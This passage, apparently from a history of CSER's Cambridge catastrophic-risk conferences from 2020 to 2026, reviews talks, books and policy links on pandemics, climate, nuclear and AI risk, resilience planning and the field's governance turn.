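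Rees's own figures are hard to reconcile too. In the New Statesman lecture, Rees said that a large asteroid causes a global catastrophe about once in ten million years, and that the annual risk of nuclear destruction during the Cold War was about 10,000 times higher. That puts the nuclear risk at one in a thousand a year, or roughly 4% over 45 years. But Rees also quoted President Kennedy as putting the odds of disaster in the Cuban missile crisis alone at "between one in three and evens".

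### What had changed since 2003

Two months before the conference, Rees gave an online talk on three trends that make global catastrophes more likely. The abstract (University of Cambridge, 2020) lists growing pressure on the biosphere, a more interconnected world in which pandemics and breakdowns spread quickly, and technologies that let small groups cause massive disruption "via error or terror". All three were already in the 2014 lecture, and the pandemic had since tested the second.

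Rees had warned in 2014 that modern societies would be vulnerable to breakdown as soon as hospitals overflowed, even with a death rate well below 1%. Hospitals in several countries overflowed in 2020, but their societies kept functioning. Writing in Beard and colleagues, Rees credited this partly to phones and the internet, which helped people cope far better with the shutdowns. His 2014 warning had left out that the connections that spread a disease could also help people live with it. His complaint about preparation held up better. Rees (2021), in *How easy would it be to snuff out humanity this century?*, blamed politicians and the public for playing down anything distant or global.

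Nancy Connell of Johns Hopkins University compared the life sciences in 2003 and 2020. In a later chapter in Beard and colleagues, Connell, Kelsey Lane Warmbrod and Kobi Leins describe rapid advances in genomics, synthetic biology and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. Governments still relied heavily on the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty from the 1970s. Rees had predicted in his book that by 2020 a biological accident or attack would have killed a million people. Because the origin of COVID-19 remains in dispute, nobody can say whether that prediction came true.

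Rees had said in 2014 that asteroids and volcanoes pose the same annual risk as they did to the Neanderthals. Doug Erwin of the Smithsonian Institution and Lindley Johnson, NASA's planetary defence officer, both spoke in 2020 and then wrote a chapter with Lara Mani of CSER for Beard and colleagues. They argued that this risk is growing because human society has become larger and more complex. They were referring to how much harm the hazards would do, whereas Rees was referring to how often they occur. Their use of "risk" better fits the formula from the first conference, which also counts vulnerability and exposure.

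Johnson's subject is also the clearest case of a risk that people have learned to manage. Astronomers can track asteroids and predict impacts, and Rees noted in the New Statesman that changing an asteroid's speed by a millimetre per second a few years before impact would be enough to make it miss. There is no comparable way to prevent a supervolcano from erupting.

Other speakers thought the book was incomplete. "Error or terror" covers people who cause a catastrophe by accident or on purpose. CSER's *Global Justice and Global Catastrophic Risk* proposes injustice as a driver of risk that fits neither description, since elites may create it deliberately without intending its effect on global risk. For example, inequality affects who can respond to a danger and whether people have an incentive to operate safely. Natalie Jones, one of the students behind the parliamentary group for future generations,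 developed the idea in a chapter of the 2023 book.

This led to a disagreement about causes. Malcolm Potts, a professor of public health at Berkeley, called in 2020 for action to slow population growth, which Kuhlemann had called an unsexy risk. Luke Kemp of CSER, writing on climate change in Beard and colleagues, blamed a "tragedy of the elite", in which unjust systems give a small number of actors the power and incentive to do great harm. If Kemp is right, family planning will do little for the climate, because a few powerful actors cause most of the damage. The two positions are compatible for some other problems, such as the loss of farmland and wild habitat, which depends on both population and consumption.

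### How far AI figured

AI took up a full day of the 2016 conference. None of the eleven talks that CSER filmed in 2018 has AI in its title, though Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University did discuss *Ex Machina*, a film about a robot that manipulates its human tester, in a talk on creativity and imagination in the study of risk. None of the seven sessions in 2020 was about AI either. CSER's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020) mentions AI once, alongside climate change, as a risk that arises from long-term progress. OpenAI had published its language model GPT-3 less than six months earlier.

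CSER was still interested in AI. In February 2020 Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to organise a workshop on AI safety at a large AI conference in New York, and John Burden was about to join CSER as a researcher on the risks of general AI. As with the journal issue after the first conference, the most likely explanation is that AI specialists had better places to meet. The organisers also had less reason to set aside a day for them when the programme was built on shared problems of method, or on a book from 2003.

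In their introduction, Beard and colleagues warned that the field was showing signs of "disciplinary fracture" between people who work on environmental risks and people who work on technological ones. No panel in 2020 had covered AI, but they gave it two of the book's ten chapters. Many of the other chapters came out of those panels. Burden and two co-authors wrote a history of research on making advanced AI safe, and described this research as a rigorous discipline that was still surprisingly small.

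The other chapter, by Matthijs Maas and two colleagues, dealt with military AI. They thought autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near future, mainly because of the weapons' cost and the number that countries could produce. Both can change within a few years. They were more worried about AI in and around nuclear forces, where it might automate a decision to launch or put pressure on the people making it. That risk doesn't depend on building a large stock of new weapons, since the warheads already exist.

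## The 2022, 2024 and 2026 conferences and the turn to governance

CSER held its fourth conference at Jesus College from 19 to 21 April 2022, with AI back on the programme. The first day covered future risks, the second real catastrophes and the third global solutions. This time anyone could follow the talks online for free, according to the announcement *Free to attend* (2022).

CSER also presented A Science of Global Risk, its Templeton-funded research project, at the conference. In the conference booklet, CSER (2022) divided the project into three strands. Researchers would forecast risks and model the connections between them, develop policy proposals with outside partners, and find more people to use the results. CSER described its approach as the hypothesis that protecting humanity's future requires a science of global risk that is rigorous, creative and open to diverse groups, and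 that produces proposals governments can adopt within the existing policy landscape. The booklet describes no result that would count against this, so it is closer to a statement of aims than a testable hypothesis.

The second day's speakers looked for lessons in disasters such as the Fukushima accident and COVID-19. Public discussion of such events is often too narrow and draws the wrong lessons, according to CSER's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2022* (2022). Lalitha Sundaram, who studies biological risk at CSER, spoke about AIDS and other chronic diseases as global catastrophic risks. AIDS has killed more than 40 million people, which is far above the threshold of a million deaths in one chapter of the 2023 book but far below the alternative threshold of 10% of humanity. Because the deaths came over four decades, AIDS also fits Kuhlemann's description of a risk that people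 get used to.

### Forecasting and regulating AI

Tina Park of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together, opened the AI session with a keynote on the difficulty of involving more people in AI development. Three months later, Park (2022) set out four principles in *Making AI Inclusive*: developers should recognise participation as labour, address the imbalance of power between themselves and the people they consult, involve those people at every stage, and include them when applying other principles for responsible AI. Some practitioners told Park that they had to be creative to get any feedback from outside the project team, because their organisations gave it little priority.

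A panel on forecasting risks from AI followed. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, spoke about exploring future risks analytically, and Shahar Avin of CSER spoke about exploring them through role-play. An analyst can work out what follows from an assumption, and players acting as governments or companies can show how one side's move might provoke another's, but neither method produces a probability. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge, spoke about scaling (making AI systems more capable with more data and computing power), alignment (getting them to pursue the goals people intend) and existential risk.

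Park's approach of consulting the people who live with an AI system is hard to apply to Krueger's subject, the loss of control over a system far more capable than any human. Consultation is a good way to discover harms people have noticed, but nobody has lived through such a loss of control. It is more useful for deciding how much of that risk is acceptable, a decision that shouldn't be left to engineers.

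On the third day Shin-Shin Hua, a competition and technology lawyer affiliated with CSER, gave a talk on AI regulation subtitled "governing the ungovernable?". Hua was studying how competition policy affects the risks from AI. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit their output, so it could also stop AI companies from agreeing to slow down for safety.

### The horizon-scanning workshop

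Luke Kemp of CSER gave a talk on the strengths and limits of different forecasting methods, and in the afternoon ran a workshop on horizon scanning, a structured search for emerging issues. *Meeting sustainable development goals via robotics and autonomous systems* distinguishes between scans that search documents, such as patents and scientific papers, and scans that consult experts. The paper used a three-step consultation. Its organisers wrote directly to 1,078 people and recruited others through mailing lists, social media and recommendations, and 102 people answered the questionnaire.

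CSER had already run scans in bioengineering, dual-use research and global health. Kemp's participants used the results to map possible future biological catastrophes. This is a sensible second step, since a list of worrying developments does not show how they might combine. But experts can only raise issues that at least one of them has thought of, and the ranking depends on who answers.

### Letwin's case for fallback systems

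Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister responsible for national resilience, closed the conference with a talk called "Planning for Catastrophe: Why Resilience Equals Fallback". He had already made this argument in *Apocalypse How?* (2020), a book that alternates between argument and fiction. In the story, a traffic controller in Swindon finds at midnight on 31 December 2037 that his screen is blank and his phone has no signal, because the electricity grid and the networks that depend on it have failed. The outage lasts five days and kills many thousands of people, according to a review in Newcastle University's *Disaster Management in a Crisis*.

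Letwin argued that a government needs two teams because no defence is perfect. A "green" team tries to prevent networks from failing. It can't guard against every attack, so it has to estimate which are most likely. A "red" team assumes that the defences have failed and plans how people will manage. Letwin wanted this team to ignore probabilities and work through the worst cases, including what they would be like for the people living through them. The fallbacks can be old-fashioned, such as walkie-talkies, analogue phone lines, and records of critical infrastructure that people can read without a computer.

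This approach appeals to the field because the red team doesn't have to guess the cause. A walkie-talkie works equally well after a solar storm, a cyberattack or a software error, so planners can avoid much of the difficulty Baum faced with nuclear war.

Deciding which fallbacks are worth the money still requires an estimate of how likely a disaster is. Suppose a fallback costs £50 million a year and would halve the £10 billion cost of a long outage. It would save £5 billion in an outage, so it pays for itself only if the chance of one is above 1% a year. The finance ministry will want to know that chance even if the red team does not. The argument for fallbacks also applies only to disasters that leave enough people and equipment to run them.

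Letwin knew that funding was the main difficulty. In the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), he described years of failing to interest colleagues outside the Ministry of Defence in risks other than attacks on the country. His example was the satellite signals that deliveries, transport and finance rely on for position and time. Officials had written a strategy for protecting the signals, but as Letwin understood it, no ministry wanted to take responsibility for this work because none had a budget for it.

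According to *Reviewing politics* (2020), a New Statesman review of Letwin's book, he proposed making one person responsible for national resilience, supported by a small team of experts. By June 2021 he was telling a Lords committee that neither a minister nor a ministry would solve the problem, because the Treasury would starve both of funds. He now wanted an independent body set up by law, like the committee that advises Parliament on climate change, to report publicly on what the government had failed to prepare for. This body could embarrass ministers but would have no power to spend money. Rees, who sat on the Lords committee, told the meeting that everyone should read Letwin's book. Letwin spoke at CSER's conference ten months later.

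### Disaster risk reduction in 2022 and 2024

CSER's researchers had been urging the field to learn from disaster risk reduction since the report on drivers of catastrophic risk that followed the 2018 conference. At the 2022 conference, Jenty Kirsch-Wood, who led risk analysis at the UN's disaster risk office, UNDRR, gave a keynote on the office's preparations for systemic and cascading catastrophes. Later that morning, Maxime Stauffer of the Simon Institute, a Geneva organisation that works on long-term governance, spoke about engaging with global institutions. Five weeks later, Clarissa Rios Rojas of CSER presented at the UN's disaster risk conference, according to CSER's list of events.

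The links were closer still at the fifth conference, on 17 and 18 September 2024. Mami Mizutori, a former head of UNDRR, gave the keynote, "Are we doing a better job to stay safe and alive?". One of the two respondents came from the Simon Institute. The programme, CSER's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2024* (2024), lists five sessions, each with one co-chair from CSER and one from elsewhere:

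| Session | Outside co-chair |
|---|---|
| Emerging technical and scientific challenges and solutions | Nina Desai, Global Health Visions |
| Systemic risk and global catastrophic risk | Pia-Johanna Schweizer, Research Institute for Sustainability, Potsdam |
| Risk reduction, response and resilience | Jenty Kirsch-Wood, UNDRR |
| Intergovernmental governance | Pamla Gopaul, African Union Development Agency |
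| What history might tell us about the field's future | Julia Irwin, Louisiana State University |

Chairing a session takes more commitment than giving a talk. Outside the conference, UNDRR and the International Science Council, a global body of scientific organisations, also commissioned a report on catastrophic and existential risks in collaboration with CSER and the Simon Institute. The people named in it include Stauffer and CSER's director, Amadae.

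This is good evidence that CSER has built a lasting connection with an established community, which was the harder of its two original aims. It is weaker evidence that the conference helped build it. CSER may have met these people there, or it may have invited them because they were already working together.

### Systemic risk and history

CSER admitted in its call for papers that little work had combined the study of systemic risk with that of global catastrophic risk. Systemic risk arises from the links between systems, which allow a local failure to spread. Laurie Laybourn of Chatham House and the University of Exeter gave a talk on an example, "derailment risk", the possibility that the consequences of the climate crisis will make it harder to deal with its causes. For instance, a government that has to pay for repeated floods has less money and attention for cutting emissions, and if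 it cuts them more slowly, the floods get worse.

David Manheim, a researcher on extreme risks, asked whether reducing such risks would bring other benefits. This matters politically because a government might never fund a defence against a catastrophe it doesn't expect, but could well fund one that also helps with ordinary floods or food shortages.

The history session was also meant to fill a gap. CSER's organisers thought the field had relied too much on "big history", which covers very long periods, and invited more focused studies. Lukas Schemper, for instance, spoke about a century of cooperation between governments on natural disasters. Researchers can use such studies to learn which institutions worked and why others failed. They can learn less about extinction, because humanity survived every disaster in the record.

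### AI in 2024

None of the five sessions was about AI. Judging by their titles, two of the 25 session talks (8%) were about AI, one on its spread in the global South and one on the safety of complex systems made up of people and AI. The subject was much more common among the posters, with eight out of 30 (27%), or nine counting one on autonomous weapons. This may be because the organisers chose session themes with little room for AI, while many of the people who answered the call were working on it.

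At least four of the eight posters were about regulation, auditing or international agreements. Paolo Bova of Teesside University, for example, presented one on the incentives of auditors who check whether AI companies behave safely. In an earlier paper, Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han had used game theory to compare two ways for a government to reward private regulators.

Bova and his co-authors recommended paying regulators by default and withholding the money if they miss unsafe behaviour they should have detected. This gives regulators a reason to stay alert even when nearly every company behaves well. A bounty for each unsafe company caught would probably be a weaker incentive, because companies are likely to behave better when regulators look closely, which leaves fewer violations to find and less reward for inventing better tests. The weakness of withholding payment is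 that somebody else has to discover what the regulators missed, and with a dangerous AI system that may happen only after it has done harm.

### The 2024 statement of principles

On the conference page, CSER mentioned that its researchers and others had signed a statement of "essential principles for long-term survival". CSER (2024) had published the statement on 11 March, six months before the conference, with 27 named supporters. These included the centre's three founders (Price, Rees and Tallinn), the philosopher Toby Ord and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

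Much of the statement is about past mistakes by experts. Eminent academics once warned that hundreds of millions of people were doomed to die in famines, and others warned that humanity was degenerating. The resulting campaigns did great harm to people the campaigners thought unfit to make their own decisions about having children. The signatories concluded that researchers must be open about their evidence and reasoning. They said scientists should identify and measure new threats, but everyone must have a say in how society responds, especially the people most likely to suffer.

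This history is awkward for the earlier conferences, where Kuhlemann had used overpopulation as a main example of a neglected risk and Potts had called for slower population growth. Neither was endorsing coercion by doing so, but the signatories were clearly worried about what alarm over population had led to before.

They also insisted that attention to long-term threats must not mean neglecting present injustice. The only AI danger they named was autonomous weapons, even though Tallinn had helped to found CSER out of concern about much more powerful AI. That may have made the text easier for a varied group to sign. The principles are also very general and include no commitment that an outsider could check. Futerman (2023) reported in *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* that a group of researchers had made a similar appeal for a diversity of methods and perspectives after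 a workshop that CSER ran with the Future of Humanity Institute.

### The 2026 conference

CSER devoted one of the conference's three days to global solutions in 2022 and one of its five sessions to intergovernmental governance in 2024. It made governance the theme of the whole 2026 conference, which the University of Cambridge advertised for 17 and 18 September at Magdalene College. *CSER's Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk* (2026), a notice from C2D3, the university's data science centre, invited posters for one open session and four sessions on set subjects: preparing for pandemics, the governance of extreme climate change, nuclear weapons and geopolitics, and "AI and emerging technologies".

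AI therefore had a place in the conference's structure again, although it shared the session with other technologies. Everybody whose poster CSER accepted could also give a five-minute talk. Presenters had to pay their own costs, including the registration fee, but CSER offered a limited number of bursaries to people who needed help. Only the announced plan is publicly known, as CSER does not appear to have released a full programme or an account of what the speakers argued.

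The choice of theme fits what many researchers on catastrophic risk now think. In November 2026 the journal *One Earth* published a horizon scan of emerging or neglected contributors to global catastrophe, led by Giuseppe Dal Prá of the Odyssean Institute and William Sutherland of Cambridge. According to a summary by Cremades (2026), one of its 30 authors, the experts ranked AI in nuclear weapons systems first and weak state capacity second. Five of the top fifteen issues centred on AI and six on climate change, but nearly all of them depended on whether states and international bodies could respond.

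The experts did the scan in 2024, and the results appeared two years later. Cremades noted that by then several of the issues, including autonomous weapons in active conflicts, had moved "from horizon to headlines". That confirms that the experts chose well, but governments received the published warning after some of the problems had arrived.

### The "leading regular gathering"

In 2022 CSER described its conference as "the leading regular gathering" for scholars and policymakers working on the greatest risks facing humanity. Its most obvious rival was the conference series that the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative had started in 2021. CSER's series had run longer, with three earlier conferences, but Stanford held conferences more often in those years and published proceedings of its 2023 conference.

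"Regular" is therefore fair, allowing for the pandemic. "Leading" could refer to size, quality or influence, and CSER gave no evidence for any of them. In its announcement for 2024, CSER described the conference more modestly, as "aimed at fostering the field". The two groups also overlapped. Paul Edwards, who helped to found the Stanford initiative, signed the 2024 statement, and Trond Arne Undheim of Stanford presented a poster in Cambridge that September.

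### Two books and a master's course

*The Era of Global Risk*, published in 2023, grew partly out of the conference's 2020 panels. In 2024 CSER also claimed a looser link, saying that many researchers in the network it had established had contributed to the book. CSER then used the book to reach a wider audience, for example by making it the starting point for a panel discussion at an alumni festival, which the University of Cambridge advertised at £15 a ticket.

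The only visible link between *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024) and the conferences is an advertisement in the 2024 programme, in which CSER presented the book as a collection of key texts by researchers in and around the centre. One chapter, *Democratising Risk*, criticises what Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp call the techno-utopian approach. According to this approach, a future with the most advanced technology possible could contain an enormous amount of value, failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe, and humanity has an overwhelming duty to prevent that failure, if necessary by exceptional means. Cremer and Kemp found many of these ideas in the field's most widely read publications. The ideas matter to the field's definitions, because anyone who counts the loss of humanity's potential as an existential risk needs some idea of what that potential is.

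CSER's master's course in global risk and resilience admitted its first students in October 2025. It gives the field a steady supply of people with formal training, which a two-day conference cannot do, but no published source links the course's creation to the conference.
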